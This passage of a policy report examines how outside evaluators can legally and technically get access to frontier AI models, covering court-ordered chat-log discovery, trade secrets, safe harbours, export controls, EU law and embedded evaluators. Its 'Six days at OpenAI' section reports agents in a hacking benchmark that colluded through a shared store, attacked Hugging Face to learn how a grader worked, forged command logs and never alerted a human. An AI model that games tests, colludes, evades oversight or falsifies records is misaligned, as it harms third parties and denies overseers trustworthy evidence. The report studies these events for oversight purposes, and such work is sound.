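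District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. According to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026), he reasoned that conversations that don't reproduce an article can still be relevant to fair use, the defence that OpenAI's copying was lawful, because they may show whether ChatGPT competes with the originals. Stein accepted that users have a sincere interest in privacy, but found three safeguards sufficient: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting what the parties may do with evidence. He distinguished the wiretap case because ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily.

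Carrying out the orders caused further disputes. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) records that Wang had extended the release to the other group of plaintiffs and refused to suspend it. Whitford and Rubenfeld's *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* (2026) reports that in January she found OpenAI had redacted far too much of the conversations and told it to redo the work quickly. In March she ordered the release of another 88 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these dated from before OpenAI installed a filter against repeating protected text.

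In July the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversations and hiding for two years that it had tools to search for their content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI denied violating an order to preserve evidence or misrepresenting its search abilities (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). In early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on the copyright claims (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

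The orders weaken the argument that privacy always prevents a developer from showing conversations to outsiders, but they give researchers no right to see anything. Parties to a lawsuit, unlike researchers, can demand relevant evidence, and a court can punish anyone who misuses it. Stein only had to decide whether Wang's orders were clearly wrong or contrary to law, so another judge could reasonably prefer search terms, as the judge in the Noom case did.

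The plaintiffs had their own reason to refuse search terms, since negotiating them would reveal their lawyers' preparation. An institute has the same problem when a developer wants to see its test questions. An enclave could have run the plaintiffs' secret search on all 20 million conversations and released only the matches, so that neither side learned more than it needed. This would have worked less well for the fair-use argument, which depends on what ordinary conversations contain. A program could have counted the conversations in each category, but lawyers who doubted the categories would have asked to read examples.

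The case also creates a risk for evaluators. If a developer stores the institute's questions about pathogens, a court could order the developer to release them in an unrelated lawsuit. An enclave that keeps no copy largely avoids this risk. Developers might respond to such orders by storing fewer conversations of any kind, which would protect users but leave less evidence of how models behave in practice.

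Voluntary sharing also carries legal risk. In September 2026, two users filed a proposed class action over the review of millions of ChatGPT conversations by "strangers" at other companies. They claim that OpenAI misled them and had no consent for the review (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). The claim is unproven, but it gives developers a reason to prefer studies in which outsiders never read conversations.

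### Trade secrets

A model's weights, architecture and training methods can all be trade secrets. Information qualifies under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, has a similar test. A developer that gave its weights to anyone who asked would soon lose trade secret protection for them.

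A developer doesn't normally lose its rights in a secret by giving evaluators controlled access to it. Companies routinely show secrets to suppliers and investors under confidentiality agreements and keep their rights. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators access only to what they need, for a set period, with technical, procedural and contractual controls. These measures would also help a developer show a court that it had protected its secrets. An enclave should further strengthen the developer's position because it keeps the weights from the evaluator altogether.

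Secrets that an evaluator works out from results are harder to protect, because both laws generally permit reverse engineering, which means studying a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works. If an institute calculated a model's hidden width from the logits it received, it might have acquired the secret lawfully unless it had promised not to try. So the developer needs a contract that restricts reverse engineering, as well as limits on what leaves the enclave. A broad ban could forbid the safety study itself, since looking for a hidden aim in a model's activations is a form of reverse engineering. The contract should therefore forbid particular uses, such as reconstructing the architecture or building a competing model.

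Trade-secret law also has exceptions for reporting wrongdoing. The American act protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. The European directive has a wider exception for people who reveal misconduct to protect the public interest. A PET does not remove these rights but can make them less useful, because an evaluator who receives only a score has little evidence to report.

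### Contracts and safe harbours

Most researchers who test a commercial model have no special agreement with its developer. They use an ordinary account under terms of service that commonly forbid reverse engineering, bypassing safeguards or requesting dangerous content. A serious safety test may require all three. The developer can close the account without going to court, which may end the study.

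*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two commitments for developers. In a legal safe harbour, the developer promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing faults. In a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend their accounts for such work. To stop people who are simply misusing the model from claiming this protection, the developer could let universities or other independent bodies approve researchers, or provide a fair way to appeal against a suspension.

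Some developers have since offered narrower permission through bug bounties, which pay people for finding faults. In 2025 OpenAI invited selected researchers to look for prompts that would defeat its biological safeguards. Participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement that covered their prompts, the model's replies and their findings. Confidentiality is reasonable for a working method of getting pathogen instructions, but it also means that the public depends on OpenAI to learn how well the safeguards performed. Longpre and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to work without a developer's invitation.

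An enclave doesn't lift a ban on testing or publication. Organisations that use one normally sign an agreement with the developer, and they can negotiate the right to publish then. Anthropic's pilot on usage records showed that a developer can limit its review to listed subjects, such as user privacy and confidential information. Organisations should also ask for a deadline for that review, since a developer could otherwise delay an unwelcome result until it has replaced the model.

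### Computer misuse and circumvention in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one has. Researchers long feared that breaking a website's terms could count as a crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for his work. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the act, because his improper purpose did not make the database off limits to him. NTIA noted that the decision might narrow the risk for researchers who collect data from websites but had not fully removed their fears.

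This reading suits arrangements that put technical limits on what researchers can do. A researcher working in an enclave is authorised to run approved commands, and the software blocks all others. Someone who broke through those limits could be prosecuted. It would be harder to prosecute someone under this act for hiding confidential information in results they were allowed to export, although the developer could still sue for breach of contract or theft of trade secrets.

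Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't prevent a company from suing. Because it concerns security flaws, a study of whether a model deceives its users may not qualify.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. In 2024, researchers asked for one that would cover testing AI systems for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Librarian refused, following the Copyright Office's conclusion that the researchers' difficulties came largely from companies' control over accounts and terms of service, not from section 1201. The current exemptions last until October 2027. It is still uncertain how far section 1201 applies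 to tricking a chatbot with a prompt, and no exemption specifically covers researchers who do this without the developer's permission.

### Export controls and classified questions

Export rules can apply even when nothing leaves the country. In the United States, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country. An American developer that gave controlled information to a British evaluator in California might therefore need a licence.

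In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, using a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in training. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Weights are still subject to general restrictions on exports to sanctioned countries and for weapons programmes, and a future government could bring back a control specific to weights.

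If weights or other technical data need an export licence, the easiest solution is to keep them in an enclave in the developer's own country and send only results abroad. Under US rules, sending unclassified technology abroad is not an export if it stays encrypted all the way from sender to recipient, nobody else receives the means to decrypt it, and the sender does not intend to store it in certain countries. But an enclave has to decrypt the weights to use them, and it is unclear under the rules whether a rented enclave abroad counts as a recipient or as an extension of the developer's protected systems.

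Export controls can also cover the institute's questions. US rules cover unpublished technology for producing listed pathogens, and Britain also restricts electronic transfers of sensitive technology. The institute could therefore need a licence to send a developer in another country a question containing an unpublished production step. Using an enclave in the institute's own country would avoid sending the question abroad, but the developer would then have to send the weights abroad. Double-blind testing at least keeps the question from the developer's foreign staff.

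Encryption helps much less with classified material. Staff normally need security clearance to handle it, and they may process it only on systems that the government has approved. The US Atomic Energy Act treats most information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone writes it down, unless the government declassifies it. Even if a cloud company can't read a classified test question, that alone doesn't permit an institute to put the question into a commercial enclave. The government can instead bring the model into a classified environment, as the US National Nuclear Security Administration did in 2024 when it tested Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet at the top-secret level. The developer may then be unable to see the full results, because they can be classified too.

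### What PETs change

| Obstacle | Effect of a PET | What the parties still need |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer of users' conversations abroad | Removed, if only anonymous results leave | Evidence that the results identify nobody |
| Legal basis and purpose for analysing conversations | Reduced | A lawful ground and honest information for users |
| Court orders to release stored questions | Reduced, if the enclave keeps no copy | A check that no other copy exists |
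| Loss of trade-secret protection | Reduced | Confidentiality terms and limits on reverse engineering |
| Bans on testing or publication | Untouched | The developer's permission or a safe harbour |
| Computer-misuse and circumvention claims against researchers without permission | Untouched | Authorisation, an exemption or a change in the law |
| Export of weights | Removed, if they stay in the country; uncertain, if an enclave abroad decrypts them | A decision on where to put the enclave, and perhaps a licence |
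| Export of hazardous test questions | Reduced, if the developer's staff can't read them | A licence where the questions cross a border and the rules cover them |
| Classified test questions | Untouched | Cleared staff and an approved system |

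## Access by law, by commitment and on the developer's premises

A developer can refuse to load its weights into an enclave, even if the enclave would protect them. If a developer refuses access, the institute needs a law that compels it or a public promise that it can hold the developer to. A developer that agrees to give access may not need new technology, because outsiders can work in its offices under contract and read the confidential material there.

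### What European law compels

| Provision | Who gets access | To what | How it protects secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 91 | The European Commission | Technical documents and any other information it needs to check compliance | A legal duty of confidentiality (Article 78) |
| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission's AI Office, or independent experts it appoints | The model, through an API or other technical means, and its source code | The same duty |
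| Code of Practice | Independent evaluators that the developer accepts | After release: the most capable version, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards | Security measures and terms that the developer sets |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted | Data held by very large online platforms and search engines | Security conditions for the researchers; the platform can propose a safer alternative |

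Of these four, only the AI Act lets anyone examine a closed model against its developer's wishes, and it gives that power to a public authority. The AI Office can examine a model under Article 92 if the information obtained under Article 91 isn't enough to determine whether the developer is complying, or if it wants to investigate a large-scale risk from one of the most capable models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

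The institute can't invoke either article itself, but it could take part if the AI Office appointed its staff as experts. A panel of independent scientists can also prompt an investigation by alerting the AI Office to a risk.

Article 78 works like a confidentiality agreement with the force of law. Officials and experts may demand only what they strictly need, must protect it against intruders, and must delete it when they no longer need it. These rules protect the developer better than the evaluator. Article 92 doesn't require a developer to discard the prompts it receives, so the AI Office would run the same risk as the institute if it sent secret biology questions through an ordinary API. Article 92's reference to other technical means is broad enough to allow a double-blind test instead.

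The Code of Practice covers more routine testing, but developers choose whether to sign it, and Meta declined in 2025. Signatories promise to give evaluators the "appropriate" access they need before a release, and to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access afterwards. They also promise not to delay publication of the findings by more than 30 working days, unless publishing would seriously increase the risk. A signatory does not need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched for qualified evaluators before the release and found none.

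Article 40 of the Digital Services Act is the only one of the four that researchers can initiate. They apply to a national regulator and must show that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and are studying a systemic risk in the EU. A platform can object that the request endangers its security or trade secrets, but must then propose another way to provide the data. Under rules in force since October 2025, the regulator can specify a secure processing environment for the data, which gives PETs a role in the procedure.

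The article applies to a service only after the Commission has designated it as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025, and in early 2026 the Commission was still considering a designation. A chatbot can also come under the act as part of a designated platform. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over its chatbot, Grok. Article 40 would suit a study of usage records, but the institute couldn't use it to get activations because it provides data rather than a model to test.

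### What American law leaves out

In November 2026, federal audit requirements for the leading AI companies were still proposals, according to Goyal and colleagues. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Goyal and colleagues point out that the July break-in at Hugging Face didn't trigger the reporting requirement. The law defines such incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk, and covers dangerous model behaviour only outside an evaluation, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked during one.

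Two other Californian bills concerned auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Both bills could have helped an institute show that it was competent and honest, but neither, as first drafted, would have required a developer to give it access.

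American authorities can demand evidence for their own investigations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an industry-wide inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can compel companies to produce documents but may not publish their trade secrets. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November and that the state's attorney general alleged the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Lawyers and officials may see a great deal of evidence through these cases, but researchers have no right to it. The one outside investigation of the break-in took place because OpenAI agreed to it.

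### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) went to OpenAI's offices to study the incident, as they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. They planned a two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days at the offices between 29 July and 16 August 2026.

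They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

| | What the investigators had | What they did not have |
|---|---|---|
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged | Direct access to OpenAI's systems |
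| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cybersecurity filters off, to help analyse the records | The internal research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| People | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Time to check every finding by hand |
| Subject | The seven questions | The causes in training, the safeguards and OpenAI's own response |
| Publication | The right to describe the general scope and terms of the work | The final say over other non-public information, which OpenAI could redact |

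The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve hidden text as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed that they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents eventually used the store for messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

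The agents had quickly worked out how to generate the hidden text for any task, but their reasoning showed that they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for obtaining it the wrong way. Most joined the attack hoping to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI had not used a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of the agents alerted one.

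A query counting mentions of Hugging Face would have shown how many agents took part, but it wouldn't have revealed this mistaken belief unless someone had thought to look for it.

The investigators also had to check whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts. OpenAI first selected about 80 for them, then about 200 more. To test the selection, the investigators took random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. If the records were complete, they would find a transcript for nearly every message. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and found that the selected transcripts covered only about 30% of the activity. It then searched for every agent that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. These raised coverage to just over 90%.

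This was input verification without cryptography. It worked because the investigators had two sets of records to compare and OpenAI was willing to supply more. But both sets came from OpenAI, so the check could reveal missing transcripts but not a message board that OpenAI had withheld entirely.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also experimented with forging the record of a command or its output. The investigators found only small forgeries that were easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out better ones. A PET would not have solved this problem, because a log can be false from the start even if nobody alters it later.

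Three people could read only a tiny part of this material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million and a person reads 300 tokens a minute for eight hours a day, reading them all would take

1,300 × 2,000,000 ÷ (300 × 480) ≈ 18,000 working days

The three investigators had 18 between them. They therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. These agents made mistakes that took time to discover. One left much of the data out of a chart, and another summarised an attempt to plant malicious code at Hugging Face without making clear that the attempt was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the incident had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they doubted that they would have noticed if it had.

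OpenAI's right to redact reduced how much readers could check. The investigators quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times in their private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public one. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust them on this, but the three investigators risk their reputations if they are wrong.

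METR took no payment, but Wijk and colleagues acknowledge considering whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and say this affected some of their decisions when drafting the report and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. An institute with a legal right to return would have less reason to worry about this.

METR had proposed a broader inquiry the day before the agreement. The Decoder reports that the inquiry would have involved looking for the cause in particular training runs and assessing whether the developer's remedies were likely to work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

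### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in his company, with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. Later that month, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The accord commits the companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). That wording doesn't specify who the auditor is, what it may see or what it may publish, so these details depend on each company's contracts.

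| Developer | Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Six METR staff | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Six people from Apollo Research, for four months | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to freely |
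| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | One training run |
| OpenAI | Transluce, for six weeks | How good and how complete OpenAI's own alignment tests are | No public results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Models' internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to what the companies promised. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories but can't veto a finding, and METR may publicly disagree with a redaction. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant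 control over what outside reviewers published.

Anthropic has a closer business relationship with another evaluator, Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard. Faculty's staff could still do careful technical work, but the public would have more reason to doubt a favourable result.

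OpenAI signed its four agreements on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. None of the four agreements provides for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, whereas METR may report on Anthropic's practices. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's study is narrower than the one METR proposed.

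Much of the criticism concerns conversations with staff. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both sides.

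Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI hold back a true statement that only its staff could support. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Employees may be cautious even with an approved assessor. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whichever account is right, the dismissals may make other employees less willing to volunteer information. METR wants developers to allow private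 interviews with staff, which would reduce this problem.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has a say over the members of some teams and sets different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism. The assessments could still be useful, because Apollo will have access to unreleased models, training data and records of how OpenAI changed its training, which is far more than replies from an API.

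By the end of November 2026, the new programmes had produced contracts and a team at work in Anthropic's offices, but OpenAI's assessments had barely started. METR had published reviews of Anthropic's August risk report in October and November, but it didn't describe either as the embedded team's work. In October it also published an account of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new ones. Anthropic had allowed a similar exercise in March. Both developers had therefore accepted fairly deep access for short, defined tasks before they promised anything more permanent.

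### Clean rooms, clean teams and trusted readers

A clean room is a place where people can consult confidential material but not take it away. It might contain a computer without an internet connection, and the owner would check any notes before anyone took them out. A clean team is a small group that may see the material but not share it with colleagues. Companies planning a merger use clean teams so that specialists can compare the two firms' prices without disclosing them to either firm's sales staff. A trusted intermediary is a neutral body that sees both sides' secrets, of the kind Bucknall and colleagues considered.

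Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend borrowing such methods from other industries. Part of an audit team could study the most sensitive information on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator would get the full text. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably do some of these audits. The proposal would also constrain auditors, for example by requiring them to disclose financial relationships and to wait before taking a job with a company they have audited.

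The METR staff at Anthropic are a clean team in this sense. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. Anthropic still withholds the architecture, because the evaluators may also work for its competitors. The exclusion reflects a basic weakness of clean rooms, which can't stop visitors from remembering what they saw. Anthropic would consider sharing architectural details if a risk assessment really depended on them.

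The work at OpenAI had some features of a clean room. The investigators began their report on site, and OpenAI then sent the partial draft to their own accounts so they could finish it elsewhere. Some later mistakes and gaps were harder to fix because the investigators no longer had the records. For instance, they couldn't establish whether one agent had actually carried out an experiment that would sacrifice its own chance of success.

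METR has also acted as a trusted reader, who can tell the public whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result without revealing the text. METR (2026) received Anthropic's unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, and judged whether the redactions in the public version and the stated reasons for them were justified. For a later report, it saw five redacted passages and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions, as described in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

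This method can cover several competing developers at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But each additional company gives the intermediary more secrets to protect. METR disclosed that earlier in 2026 attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. An intermediary that studies secrets only on the developer's computers has much less on its own systems for attackers to steal.

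Brundage and colleagues, like *Auditor in a box*, suggest using an AI system as an intermediary, in their case to summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. This needs caution, because at OpenAI Wijk and colleagues discovered some errors late even though they could inspect the original records when a summary seemed wrong. An auditor who received only the AI's summary could not discover such errors.

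### People under contract compared with PETs

| | People on the developer's premises | PETs |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Can read documents, question staff and follow up surprises | Can reveal the agreed results, within the limits on what may leave |
| Independence | Depends on who chooses, pays and can dismiss the evaluators | Prevents some interference during a test, but the developer can still refuse it |
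| Scale | Needs scarce experts for each company | Cheap to repeat once the software and agreements exist |
| Verifiability | Readers rely on the evaluators' account | Readers can check which software ran, if they trust the hardware |

People can clearly investigate in more depth than PETs when nobody knows what to look for. The investigators at OpenAI learned about the imaginary scorer by reading the agents' reasoning, and they learned how OpenAI had selected the transcripts by asking its staff. No pilot of a PET has produced a comparable account of an incident. But PETs can sometimes give researchers information from more material, because a developer may let a program process data that it would never show to a person. For example, METR's team at Anthropic can't see customer data, while the researchers in Anthropic's pilot on usage records received descriptions of users' conversations without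 reading the conversations themselves.

Neither embedding an evaluator nor using an enclave makes the evaluator independent of the developer. Embedded evaluators may come to like the people they work with, fear losing access, or hope for a job. An enclave removes some of these pressures during the test, because the program produces the same score regardless of what anyone wants. But the evaluator still has to write the test and interpret the result, and someone has to pay for that work.

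Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators who have deep access with many outside auditors who see less but are more independent. A company can host only a limited number of visitors, and the same few organisations appear in nearly every arrangement described here. If METR and Apollo both tend to miss a certain kind of problem, the developers' programmes may miss it too. Remote tests could involve universities and smaller institutes that no developer would invite into its offices, although somebody still has to review each new program.

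PETs provide the strongest evidence about narrow facts, such as which model answered a set of questions. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance and consider the top two out of reach for now. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any deception by the company that would affect their conclusions. PETs could remove some opportunities for deception, but no signed report from a chip can show that a developer has disclosed all its models, or that its staff follow the safety plan when unobserved. Inspectors can look for undisclosed models and breaches of the plan, but may still miss them.

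The institute would gain from using both, because their strengths differ. For its question about behaviour under test, a small clean team could first explore the model's internals on the developer's premises. Once the team had found a signal that reliably distinguished tests from ordinary use, it could turn the signal into a fixed calculation. An enclave could then run the calculation on every new version and release only the score. The team would need to return from time to time, because the signal might stop working as the models changed.

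For usage records, the institute could send a program to label all the conversations and have one or two cleared people read a random sample on site to check the labels. If the program had found 400 cases of dangerous biology help and the readers judged 20 out of a random 100 of them to be harmless, the better estimate would be about 320. The readers would also need to read some conversations that the program had not flagged, to learn what it had missed. Anthropic's current terms with METR exclude customer data, so the developer would have to make an exception for the readers and have a lawful basis for it.

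For an incident such as the one at Hugging Face, daily fingerprints of the agents' logs would let investigators check later that nobody had removed or changed a transcript. They would still have to look for forgeries that the agents had made before the logs were fingerprinted, and the developer would have to give them access.
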